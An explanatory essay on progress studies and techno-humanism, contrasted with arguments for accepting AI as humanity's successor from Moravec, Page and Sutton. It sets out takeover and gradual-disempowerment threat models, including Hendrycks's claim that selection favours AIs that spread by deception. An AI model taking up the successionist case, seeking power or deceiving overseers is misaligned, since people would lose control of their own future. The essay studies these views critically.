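# Progress as Human Flourishing and the Acceptance of AI as Humanity's Successor

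## What progress studies is, and what succession and disempowerment mean

Progress studies, named in 2019, is a loose movement of writers and researchers who study how scientific, technological and economic progress happens and how to get more of it. Most of its members think technology is good because it has made human lives longer, richer and freer. Some other technology optimists accept, or even welcome, a future in which artificial intelligence replaces humanity as the force that shapes the world. Both groups are enthusiastic about technology, so it is puzzling that the first would call the loss of human power a catastrophe and the second would not.

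### The movement

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed progress studies in *The Atlantic* in July 2019. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), which posts extracts on Cowen's blog, gives their definition of progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that nobody studied this as a whole. On finding and training talented students, for example, psychologists know something about which tests predict success, sociologists about how networks turn up talent, and economists about which neighbourhoods produce inventors, but they may not read the same journals or attend the same conferences. The new discipline would bring such knowledge together and put it to use.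 Collison and Cowen wanted it to study successful people, institutions and cultures and then "attempt to concoct policies and prescriptions" for more useful progress, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019).

The first reaction was mostly negative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, a blogger's report on the movement's first big meeting. Some people disliked the word "progress" because it could imply that some cultures or periods were better than others. Others asked whether historians were already doing this work. The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?* argued at length that scholars had studied progress, including its limits and its damage, for generations. Cowen replied on his blog that the original essay discussed earlier work in at least nine paragraphs.

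Most members share a story about what went wrong. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, productivity grew fast for much of the early twentieth century, then slowed around 1970 for unknown reasons. If the earlier pace had held, people would be about twice as rich today. The report's writer also mentions an argument that much of the apparent slowdown is measurement error, and found it plausible but had not yet checked it. AI is one of several hopeful signs in this story, along with solar power, space and biotechnology.

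Jason Crawford, a software engineer and start-up founder, had already started a blog called The Roots of Progress in early 2017. Many of its early posts were about topics such as what charcoal is, where steel comes from and why the bicycle took so long to invent. In Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, an interview from early 2025, he explains that he knew very little when he started and wanted the concrete details first. Soon after the *Atlantic* essay he left the technology industry to write full time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible?* (2021) reported the launch of his nonprofit, which is now the Roots of Progress Institute and has Collison and Cowen as advisers. Since 2023 the institute has run a fellowship for people who want to write about progress. It received several hundred applications for the 2026 round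 and took 31 fellows (Roots of Progress Institute, 2026). They include chip builders, economists, former diplomats, veterans and two former child actors, according to the institute's *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows*.

A timeline by the journalist Garrison Lovely in *I wrote a 4k word BBC Future article on Progress Studies*, a post on the movement's forum, gives start dates for three other institutions. The online magazine *Works in Progress* began in August 2020, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in January 2022, and the forum itself in April 2022. Stripe's publishing arm bought the magazine in February 2022. *Works in Progress* covers economic growth, housing, railways, medicine and a good deal of architecture, and now has a print edition six times a year.

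The movement held its first conference in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. The second, in 2025, drew over 350 people, according to the Roots of Progress Institute (2025). The institute expects about 400 builders, writers, policy makers and students at the third, which is due to open on 8 October 2026. The speakers include a co-chief executive of the self-driving car company Waymo and the Nobel laureate economist Michael Kremer, and one of the three tracks is on AI and robotics.

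People in progress studies hold a mix of political views. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a written exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier and Crawford compare the movement with effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Crawford lists the groups on his own side: libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning champions of "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing, reformers of scientific institutions, and ecomodernists, who look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems. The political writer Ruy Teixeira, whose impressions of the 2025 conference the Roots of Progress Institute reprints, found more political variety there than in the neighbouring "abundance" movement, which wants government to make it easier to build houses,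 power plants and the like. He also found a much stronger and more general faith in technology. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026) lists progress studies among the ideas that contributed to abundance.

People in progress studies all think that science, technology and economic growth are good and that there should be more of them. Crawford goes further, telling Lux Capital that everyone in the movement is "at some level" a humanist, who justifies progress by what it does for human life, and that everyone believes to some degree in human agency, people's ability to choose their own goals and act on them. But in the exchange with Collier he concedes that members agree less on the fundamental justification for their shared values. This matters for AI because two people can support the same vaccines and economic growth for years without finding out whether they would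 welcome a future without people.

Crawford does not speak for everyone in the movement either. A commenter on Lovely's post compared Cowen to Darwin and Crawford to Thomas Huxley, the biologist who publicly defended Darwin's theory. The commenter also thought the best work in the field was too focused on details to produce a clear ideology.

At the first conference, most of the people Astral Codex Ten's writer talked to were worried about AI safety and did not know where the technology was heading. Most of them "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway", which he attributed to loyalty to progress in general. He acknowledged that he might have drifted towards the worried attendees.

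### Disempowerment, extinction and succession

Three different outcomes go by similar names. *Human disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future. *Extinction* is the death of every human. *AI succession* is a future in which AI systems replace humans as the beings that shape the world, whether or not any humans survive.

People often confuse these. Collier complains that this happens with "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI causes some sort of existential catastrophe. She writes that she has been in plenty of conversations where one person was giving the odds of human extinction while another was worrying about a future in which AI overlords keep people on Earth as if in a lush nature preserve.

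Her preserve is a good example of disempowerment without extinction. Nobody in it has to die early or go hungry, and life there might be more comfortable than most lives are now. The inhabitants could still marry and garden, but they would have no say in what happened to the planet or anything beyond it, and no way to get it back.

Humanity could go extinct without a successor. A large enough asteroid, for example, could kill everyone and leave no civilisation, human or artificial.

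Succession could happen without violence. Suppose that over two centuries people have fewer and fewer children and hand more and more of their research, business and government to AI systems. The last humans die of old age, well looked after, and the AI systems carry on with science and settle other planets. Humanity has gone extinct and AI has succeeded it, though nobody attacked anyone and perhaps nobody objected. If the birth rate had held up, the same handover would have ended in something like Collier's preserve, with succession but no extinction.

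Disempowerment can also happen peacefully, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how it could come about through many small, often voluntary transfers of work and decisions to AI.

Whether succession always includes disempowerment depends on what "humanity" means. AI systems cannot take humanity's place while humanity still occupies it, but someone who regards AIs as our descendants could answer that humanity still holds power through them. *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work on AI risk usually treats what it wants to protect as already well defined, when in practice the meaning of "humanity" shifts. The simplest remedy is to let the word mean human beings. Then the claim that AIs are our descendants bears on how much the loss of human power matters, but cannot be used to deny that the loss took place.

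A *successionist* is someone who holds that AI succession would be good, or at least acceptable. Critics tend to use the word more broadly. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay on how such ideas might spread, applies it to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". But a person can think replacement is inevitable and dread it, and it would be odd to give that person the same label as someone who looks forward to it.

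### Three questions and two explanations

The slide from "inevitable" to "desirable" is one case of a wider muddle. Arguments about AI and the human future usually involve three questions:

- Will AI take power from humans?
- Would it be bad if it did?
- Can people prevent it?

Whether AI will take power, whether that would be bad, and whether people can prevent it are separate questions. The first calls for a forecast. The second is a matter of values, which evidence about what AI systems can do won't settle. The third depends on politics, engineering and how hard people try. Two people may both expect a takeover and dread it, yet one campaigns against it while the other gives up because she thinks nobody can stop it. A third person may think a takeover so unlikely that he has never asked himself how bad it would be.

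In live debate, these questions come up together. Eli Pariser attended this year's meeting of The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI researchers, company executives and safety activists. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) lists its main topics as whether humans can keep control of AI, whether its impact will be good or bad, and how to make sure that it serves "even one human faithfully". Asking how to make AI serve people assumes that they will have some say in the matter.

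Optimism has the same ambiguity, which is why Crawford told Lux Capital that he had never been comfortable with the word. Descriptive optimism is the belief that things are on the right track. Prescriptive optimism is a resolve to face problems and try to solve them, even if the outlook is poor. So when an optimist sounds relaxed about AI, it is hard to tell from his tone alone whether he expects things to go well, thinks that people could put them right, or would not much mind if humans lost control. People can also support AI development even when they think it could be disastrous. Astral Codex Ten's conference report parodies attendees as saying that AI could threaten the future of the human race within ten years, and that with a hard fight "we can bring that down to five".

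This leaves two rival accounts of why optimists disagree about human disempowerment.

The *values explanation* is that some of them value human agency for its own sake and others do not. Many people value agency because those who run their own affairs tend to end up healthier, richer and happier. If AI could provide those benefits without the agency, someone who valued agency only for the benefits would lose nothing he cared about, and Collier's nature preserve might suit him well enough. Someone who valued agency for its own sake would think the people in the preserve had lost something terrible, however content they were.

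The *forecast explanation* is that some of the optimists are calm about disempowerment because, unlike the others, they don't expect AI to take power from humans. On this account, the two groups might agree completely about how bad disempowerment would be.

In principle, one question would distinguish the two explanations: would it be a catastrophe if AI took power permanently but humans remained alive and comfortable? If the values explanation is right, a calm optimist and an alarmed one will disagree about the answer. If the forecast explanation is right, both will say yes and disagree only about how likely this outcome is.

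In practice, many people's values and forecasts support the same attitude towards AI. Crawford, for example, treats human agency as a guiding aim of progress, and according to Freethink's summary, one section of his book argues that AI will speed up people's empowerment "if we get AI right". His hopefulness about AI could therefore come from the forecast alone, so we can infer little from it about what he would think if the forecast failed. The useful comparisons for separating values from forecasts are between people who share a forecast but judge it differently, or who share a value but expect different futures. Some people's attitudes don't fit neatly under either explanation. For example, some think AI will take power and that this would be bad, but have stopped worrying because they see no way to prevent it.

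Optimists who are not alarmed by the prospect of humans losing control usually give reasons, though critics sometimes say they "shrug" at it. Some think that an AI could matter morally as much as a person does, or more. Others think of AIs as a kind of offspring, and others do not believe that humans are going to lose control.

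## Why techno-humanists judge technology by what it does for people

*Techno-humanism* is the view that technology is good because, and only so far as, it serves human life, well-being and agency. Jason Crawford first set it out in *Progress, humanism, agency*, an early 2022 essay on The Roots of Progress. He expanded it into a book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began to serialise online in July 2024. MIT Press will publish the book, according to *Jason Crawford*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

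### Crawford's standard of value

Crawford's 2022 essay starts from the huge rise in living standards over the past 200 years. Someone can accept the figures and still doubt that the change was for the better. Crawford imagines a "declinist" who thinks that cheap energy was not worth the pollution, or even that agriculture was a mistake. To answer the declinist, he needs a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. He finds it in humanism, which he defines as the view that "the good is that which helps us lead better lives". Better lives are longer, healthier and happier, with more choice and opportunity. Besides material comforts such as food and warmth, he counts adventure, romance, beauty, knowledge and human connection.

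Crawford uses this standard against people who romanticise nature or the past. If improving human life means altering a landscape or dropping a tradition, people, both living and future, matter more. He applies the same standard to technology. In the announcement of his book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (Roots of Progress, 2024), he writes that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves, but because they ultimately promote human well-being and flourishing". By this standard, a steel mill is good because people get bridges and ploughs from it.

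Crawford uses the word "agency" in two ways. In the 2022 essay, it is the belief that people's choices and actions shape their future. Its opposite is fatalism, such as the belief that society is too complicated for anyone to improve on purpose, or that growth must stop when some natural resource runs out. In the *Manifesto*, agency is something people can have more or less of, and progress gives them more.

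The Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1*, the book's second chapter, describes progress as humanity "gradually wresting our fate away from the gods". Hunter-gatherers ate what they could find and moved on when it ran out. Farmers chose what to grow, but one drought could ruin them. As late as the 1800s, blast furnace managers worked by instinct. In 1722 a London clergyman preached against smallpox inoculation, arguing that only God had the right to send disease. Crawford contrasts this helplessness with the response to Covid, when scientists tracked the virus by its genome and produced a vaccine in record time. By his figures, the Black Death killed 30% or more of the people in its path, the 1918 flu about 3% and Covid about 0.3%.

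The difference between the two uses matters if people ever choose to hand the world over to AI. They would be exercising the control over the future that Crawford believes people have, while giving up the control that he values. His belief in agency rules out only one reason for accepting succession, the idea that AI will replace us whatever we do, which he would call fatalism.

### Why the AIs' achievements would not make up for the loss

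Suppose that AI systems replace humanity entirely, then prove theorems no human could have followed, build cities around distant stars and write great music for one another. By Crawford's standard, these achievements are good only if they help people lead better lives, so with no people left they count for nothing. The friendships, discoveries and long healthy lives that people would otherwise have had are an enormous loss, and no amount of AI achievement can offset it.

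If some humans survive and the AIs treat them well, an AI civilisation's inventions can still benefit people, for example through medicine that cures them. Whether succession is then a loss depends on whether agency matters separately from well-being.

Crawford (2025) applies this standard to AI in the chapter *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. Labour has limited economic growth until now, but he considers models in which AI does all the work, so that output depends only on technology and capital. He quotes the economist Chad Jones, who says that the result sounds like science fiction. Machines invent everything there is to invent and then fill the universe, turning matter and energy into more AI. Despite this growth, Crawford still asks whether such an age would be a utopia or a dystopia, and he looks for the answer in what would happen to people. They might lose the meaning, identity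 and power that work gives them.

Crawford's reply to the novelist Samuel Butler supports the same view. In 1863 Butler warned that people were becoming slaves to their machines and urged them to destroy every one. Crawford replies that if depending on something makes you its slave, then a peasant is a slave to the weather and a hunter-gatherer to wild plants. He argues that people have to depend on something, and that they are freer depending on machines of their own design than living "at the mercy of luck and chance". This is a good defence of the steam engine, which does what its owners want, but not of an AI that ran the world for its own purposes. People would then be back at the mercy of something they didn't control, as Crawford thinks they were before progress.

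### Whether this is an argument or a definition

A successionist could fairly complain that this argument assumes its conclusion. If "good" means "good for humans", then a world without humans contains nothing good by definition. In *Reply to Progress, Humanism, Agency*, a discussion thread under the 2022 essay, a commenter notices something similar about the essay's main claim. The commenter replies "Tautologically correct" to Crawford's question of how to justify calling better living standards good.

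The circularity does little harm in arguments about vaccines or railways, because nearly everyone involved already agrees that human lives matter and is arguing about whether the technology will help. In arguments about AI as humanity's successor, people disagree about whether only human lives matter, so repeating that claim doesn't help.

Crawford also leaves open whether only human well-being counts. At the end of the essay, he lists questions for the movement to debate, including whether to count the well-being of animals. If a cow's well-being might count, then being human is not what makes a life count, and he would need some other reason to leave out an AI (if AIs have any well-being to consider).

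The claim that technology is not good in itself also doesn't settle whether AI successors would have value. It is plausible for equipment, since a telescope that nobody looks through is worthless. But people who welcome AI successors usually think of them as beings who would look through the telescope themselves, and the uselessness of an abandoned telescope doesn't show that a non-human astronomer would be worthless.

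In a 2024 exchange with Collier, Crawford gave a reason for his standard that goes deeper than the definition, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He is "neither a utilitarian nor an altruist", and he doesn't believe there is one universal total of value for everybody to maximise. In his view, each person has their own values, but these aren't arbitrary, because humans share a biological nature that leads all of them to value things such as life, health and happiness. Cooperation, peace and trade are valuable because people have these things in common and can all gain from dealing with one another. Crawford wants to live in a world of progress and enjoy its fruits, and he wants the same for everyone he cares about, "now or in the future". He calls this a kind of enlightened egoism.

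Egoism gives humans a reason to reject replacement by AI whether or not AI lives would have value. A person who wants herself and her children to live has a reason to oppose a future that excludes them, even if its inhabitants would be cleverer and happier than she is.

This reason is weaker against a peaceful succession through falling birth rates. Everyone alive along the way might enjoy the benefits of progress to the end, so it is hard to identify anyone who has lost something. Crawford can object if he cares about future people, or about whether there will be any. But a person who has no such concern, or who feels it towards AIs instead, has no egoistic reason to change her mind.

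*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* raises the further objection that any ethics in which each being simply pursues its own desires leads to succession anyway. AI researchers get what they want by building powerful AI, and then the AI gets what it wants by taking over the universe. A rule against aggression may not prevent this, because AI could gradually displace people without violating anyone's property rights.

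This is only partly fair to Crawford. He doesn't think all desires are equally valid, and the researchers are not the only people with desires. If most humans want to go on running the world, they have good reason to stop the few who would give it away. He would find it harder to explain why the AI would be doing anything wrong. Its nature would be different from ours, so the values he derives from human biology might not apply to it. On his view, succession can be a catastrophe for humans, but he wouldn't find it very useful to ask whether it would be one in some wider sense.

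### Well-being without power

Crawford's account of a good life includes both happiness and choice, but a world like Collier's nature preserve would offer happiness without choice. Someone who valued agency for its own sake could not accept such a world, while someone who valued only well-being could, and might even prefer it to one that humans ran badly.

Crawford's history gives someone who values only well-being one strong reason to hesitate about an AI-run world. He argues that farming can't have been a mistake, as some claim, because nobody was in a position to choose. Hunter-gatherers may have been better fed and worked less, but they could not keep their way of life when the climate changed or the population grew. Humans without control in an AI-run world would likewise be comfortable only as long as the AIs wanted them to be. So a person who cares only about well-being should want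 people to keep some power, as insurance. But if she could be certain that the AIs' kindness would last forever, she would not need the insurance and would have no objection left.

Most of the choices that Crawford celebrates in his second chapter belong to individuals: what work to do, where to live, whom to marry, how many children to have, what art to enjoy. A writer in the magazine Reason likewise describes the progress movement as judging progress by "outcomes for individual human beings". Kind AI rulers could leave nearly all individual choices alone, and might add to them, but they would take away the collective power to shape the future, which is what the 2022 essay means by agency. One commenter in the discussion thread warned Crawford that people mean very different things by the word. A government that forces its solutions on everybody can also claim to believe in human agency,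 though it doesn't want private individuals to have any. That commenter feared collective agency and wanted to protect individual agency. People who agree that agency is good might still disagree about whether a benevolent AI takeover, which would preserve only the individual kind, was a disaster.

A commenter called Alex told Crawford that his definition of humanism was "laudable but vague", and suggested making it precise with utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce. Crawford replied that he had left the idea open deliberately, because not everyone in the movement agrees on how to interpret or measure human well-being. He wrote that utilitarianism was one approach among several, and that the movement still had to work the question out. Leaving it open is a sensible way to hold together a coalition of people who want more housing and faster drug approvals.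 But it also means the coalition has no agreed way to judge a comfortable world in which humans have no power, because that depends on whether power over one's future is part of well-being.

Alex also asked how anyone could measure agency, and said he didn't know. He gave the example of two people who face the same danger, one by choice and one because the state put them there. Under standard measures of harm, such as the expected loss of healthy years of life, the two cases would be equal, but most people think they differ. Some utilitarians say the calculation should include agency, but as far as Alex knew, none had worked out how much agency is worth how much risk of death. Crawford's reply, which he called incomplete, did not address this point.

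Another commenter thought that the movement should drop humanism and keep only agency, since progress is the expansion of people's ability to act. He wrote that the best economic proxy for effective agency is participation in a consumer economy, and that about three billion people now have enough money for that. He also argued that China's escape from mass poverty began when its government stopped deliberately limiting what its people could do, and in particular stopped executing entrepreneurs. Consumer participation is a reasonable measure of how far people have come from destitution. But the inhabitants of a comfortable AI-run world could all be enthusiastic consumers, and so have plenty of agency by this measure, while deciding nothing that mattered.

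A permanent and total loss of collective power is clearly large, even without a precise way to measure it. The lack of a measure is a more serious problem when the loss is gradual. If an AI system allocates hospital beds better than doctors do and saves lives, someone has to decide whether the lives saved are worth the loss of control. The same question will come up for courts, schools and budgets, and people could answer yes each time, with good reason, and end up with no power at all.

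Crawford seems to value agency for more than its benefits. He writes in the *Manifesto* that progress is the story of humanity's climb out of poverty and disease but "more fundamentally" a story of expanding agency. For people who feel lost among modern choices, or whose choices leave them unfulfilled, he recommends better guidance on how to live and says it would be wrong to blame the expansion of choice. He is more explicit about AI, warning that people could cede their agency to it, "letting it think for us, decide for us, live for us". He illustrates this danger with the film *WALL-E*, in which machines wait on humans who have grown fat, lazy and complacent. He expects people to do better and to end up in a role like that of a board of directors, but he insists that they "must actually be managing or governing".

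Even this is not quite conclusive, because the humans in *WALL-E* are ignorant as well as powerless, and the AI hides the truth from them. Crawford counts knowledge and adventure as parts of a good life, so he could condemn the film's world for lacking those without valuing power separately. A better test would be a world where people were learned, adventurous and fully informed but still had no power. His remark about governing suggests that he would reject that world too. However, he was answering the fear that people will lose control by accident, while someone who welcomes a worthy successor recommends that they give it up on purpose.

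### Richard Ngo's case against plain techno-optimism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reached a similar position by a different route. He wrote his 2023 essay on techno-humanism in reply to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and began by agreeing with most of it. Ngo wrote that faith in technology and individual liberty was the right approach for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate both. His example was the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because the World Health Organization took precautions after other regulators had approved it.

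Ngo then listed three ways in which technology had made the world worse or more dangerous. Wars became larger, until a nuclear one could have destroyed civilisation. Oppression also grew, and his main example was factory farming, which he said kills about as many animals every year as there have ever been humans. And civilisation became more vulnerable to reckless or malicious people, such as those who might engineer a pandemic. Techno-optimists have partial answers to all three problems, and Ngo would still have been a techno-optimist if these were the only ones.

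AI changed his mind. The optimist's case depends on humans making the decisions, which used to be a safe assumption. Free people, pursuing what they want, have on the whole made the world better by human standards. But as AI systems take on longer and more complicated work, they will have to make more judgements about what is worth doing, and at some point it will no longer make sense to think of them as tools, because they will be agents with their own values. If left free, they will make the world better by their own standards, and whether humans also think it better will depend on how similar the two sets of values are. The general argument for letting technology run doesn't show how similar they will be.

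Ngo thought it most likely that AIs would be wise and kind, acting as teachers and mentors who helped people to improve without overriding their judgement. But researchers didn't understand how an AI's motivations form, and if those motivations turned out badly there would be no "reset button". He quoted the philosopher Nick Land, who expects humans to lose control of the process and celebrates it, and wrote that he read Land's words with a shudder. Because Ngo's forecast was fairly hopeful, his alarm at the alternative helps to distinguish his values from his forecast.

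Ngo borrowed the word "techno-humanism" from the historian Yuval Harari, who used it for the project of upgrading humans so that they still matter in a world full of AI. Ngo thought re-engineering brains was a long way off. His own version aimed to understand human values scientifically, and how technology could serve them, with the same ambition people bring to rockets. He wanted researchers to study the motivations of artificial minds, run experiments with new forms of voting and debate, and work out how to check the knowledge AIs produce. Some slowing of AI as a precaution would fit into this.

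Ngo acknowledged that delay in medicine and other fields leads to millions of deaths, while recklessness with AI puts a fraction of humanity's whole future at risk. The second loss is far larger on paper, but he warned against relying on such calculations, because people have used them to justify tyranny and atrocity. A reader asked why techno-humanism needed a separate name when writers such as Crawford were already both optimists and humanists. Crawford is both, but an optimism that draws on Land, as Ngo thought Andreessen's did, needs the qualification "humanist".

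Ngo's argument is less open to the charge of circularity than Crawford's, because it depends on a difference in values rather than species. He was troubled by beings outside our circle of concern, including artificial minds. His argument therefore gets weaker as AIs' values become more like ours. An AI civilisation that wanted exactly what humans at their best want would not steer the world toward anything alien to us. Ngo could still object if it overrode human judgement, but he would have to appeal to the value of agency.

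### Anthony Aguirre's case for tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would avoid the problem by not building AI agents of that kind, at least for now. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits that he calls Gates, and its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, describes what he would allow instead. He classifies AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general or highly capable. Software that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is extremely capable at one thing. Systems that combine two of these qualities are more useful and more dangerous, and need careful management. The Gates would block systems with all three, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what lies beyond it.

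Aguirre calls everything short of that *Tool AI*. It must stay under "meaningful human control", which means that people make the important decisions and that, where a system does act by itself, its makers guarantee limits on what it can do. To give such a guarantee, they must state the probability that something will go wrong and give a reason to believe that figure, as engineers already do for other equipment on which lives depend. He hopes that mathematicians and programmers will eventually be able to prove that a given AI system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch, although today they can do this only for short programs and simple properties.

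Aguirre thinks that people would give up surprisingly little without AGI. Physicists and doctors already exist, and good tools would help them work faster. Some of the most useful systems are narrow and need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But if AGI has some great benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can still get it later, once the technology is safe, whereas a disaster could not be undone.

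The weak point of this argument is that some people would die during the wait from diseases that AGI would have cured. Aguirre says only that "almost everyone" would still benefit from waiting. Someone who valued only well-being, and thought the danger small, could reasonably refuse to wait. The argument is stronger for someone who values agency, because she would see the years of waiting as worth having in themselves, since people would still run their own affairs.

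Aguirre also worries about threats to agency from other humans. Powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves, and he writes that in each case most of humanity loses "power, control, and agency". A corporation could cause this loss with a machine that obeyed it perfectly, and replacing humanity with machines is the extreme case of it.

He is more confident that his plan is desirable than that it would work. His answer to whether people can manage Tool AI is "a clear...maybe", and even that applies only to systems about as powerful as the best ones when he wrote. He admits that pushing hard on any one of the three qualities tends to increase the others, so a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from acting by itself. He also does not rule out succession forever. He writes of choosing not to supplant humanity with machines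 "at least for a while!", which a successionist willing to wait could accept.

A blunter coalition statement from March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, opposes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. The text, reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse (2026), includes the sentence "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The signatories group altering humanity with replacing it, whereas Harari's techno-humanists want to alter human beings so that nothing replaces them.

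Crawford and Aguirre differ considerably about policy. In his exchange with Collier, Crawford supported thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring afterwards and planning ahead for more dangerous ones. He opposed licences for chips, computing clusters or training runs, which he thought would halt progress and require a frightening amount of surveillance. Aguirre's Gates depend on limits to computation. Crawford also looks forward to AI that can run a company while humans act as its board, which would lie beyond Aguirre's Gates. Both want people to keep making the decisions, but they disagree about whether people could do so with AI that capable working for them.

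## The case for welcoming AI as humanity's successor

Someone who expects machines to outdo people at everything may wonder how long people can stay in charge. The Palladium magazine essay *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls this a philosophical crisis for humanism and describes two obvious responses. People can fight off despair and try to prevent the takeover, or lose faith in the human and "embrace acceleration into the post-human future". Successionists choose acceleration, but those who have explained their view at any length sound hopeful. They think that something valuable began with humans and that machines can take it further.

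The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots as intelligent as people within about fifty years, and thought that humanity would then fade away like an ageing parent while the robots made their own way in the world. He also imagined that people could join them by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer, while they were awake. A reader who believed that the copy would still be the same person could look forward to Moravec's future as a way to live longer.

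Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly defended succession at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark later wrote that Page had called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Tegmark was recalling a party conversation, so his account may not capture exactly what Page thought.

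The accusation is fair if Musk's only reason for siding with humans was that they are human. But he could have had other reasons, such as doubting that machines have any interests to weigh. And even someone who gives an AI's interests the same weight as a person's doesn't have to let it take over. Someone can think foreigners matter as much as their own neighbours and still not want a foreign government to rule them.

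### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

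Sutton begins with the political claim that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails everywhere, and that people don't agree about how to run the world. If so, nobody can order every AI researcher to stop, and a country that stopped by itself would only leave the work to others. But people can agree on one prohibition while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite ideas about how to run the world, yet they signed treaties that limited nuclear tests and banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale, so this history also gives Sutton some support. His claim also has to stay true until AI overtakes people. A government that controlled the first superintelligent system might use it to gain the dominance that he says nobody has.

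Sutton next predicts that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Human brains prove that a physical system can be intelligent, so there is something to discover, though he sets no date for discovering it. Earlier in the interview he says that large language models only mimic people and lack real goals, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. So someone who thinks current AI is overrated can still accept this step. Engineers might also build something smarter than themselves without understanding how it works, which is what worried Ngo. Sutton's prediction that AI will succeed us would still hold in that case, because it only requires that the machines exist.

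He then says that researchers won't stop at the human level. Patel had already pointed out that the program AlphaGo could beat any human at Go, and that a later program, AlphaZero, beat AlphaGo every time. The best human players were evidently far below the limit of the game. It would be an odd coincidence if the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, were the limit for thinking in general. Progress may be slower in medicine or government than in Go, which has fixed rules and lets a program play itself millions of times, but that isn't a reason to expect progress to stop.

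People might still decide to stop, as Aguirre proposes with his Gates. Sutton would have to reply that nobody could enforce such limits, so this step of the argument depends on his claim about politics. The behaviour of AI companies offers some evidence for that claim. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, says that whatever goal an organisation starts with, it ends up trying to speed up the technology. But Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If many of them feel that way, a government that stepped in might meet less resistance than Sutton expects.

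The last step in the argument is that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Humans are weaker than gorillas but control what happens to them. Sutton also uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", and money and energy help with almost any goal. Among people, though, the cleverest rarely have the most power. Physicists design nuclear weapons, but politicians decide whether to use them. An investment firm's software may trade better than its partners, but the partners keep the profits. To succeed humanity, AI has to gain power for its own purposes, and superior intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

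People might give AI systems this power, so the systems wouldn't have to seize it. In 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at AI companies were criticising "a common view inside Anthropic", the company that makes Claude, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will, and saying that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz thinks it largely repeats a line from OpenAI, a competitor. But he also thinks most AI companies have no better plan than some sort of handover, though they know people don't want one. Someone who would let AI make such decisions for people's benefit isn't necessarily a successionist, but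 she would help make Sutton's prediction come true.

### Why the argument only supports a prediction

Even if Sutton is right at every step, the four steps support only a prediction about who will hold power. None of them is about what would be good, and he acknowledges that the possible outcomes include bad ones. Patel says he agrees with all four steps and the conclusion, but he worries about it for the rest of the conversation.

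Sutton's prediction is also quite broad, since it covers augmented humans as well as AI. A techno-humanist would see a great difference between the two. If ordinary people improved their own minds and went on running the world, they would have more agency than ever, and Sutton gives no reason to think this is less likely than rule by machines. Even if some kind of succession is inevitable, people may be able to affect when it happens and what the successors are like. The timing can still matter a great deal, just as we care whether someone dies at nine or at ninety even though everyone dies eventually.

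Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, agrees with much of the prediction and dreads it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution can happen without genes, wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems will meet all three conditions, since developers will make many kinds and copy whichever ones succeed. A company whose AI has to wait for a person to approve each decision will lose business to one whose AI doesn't, and armies are under similar pressure. So organisations will give AI systems more and more independence, and the systems that spread will be the ones that are good at gaining influence, including by deception. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they feel anything.

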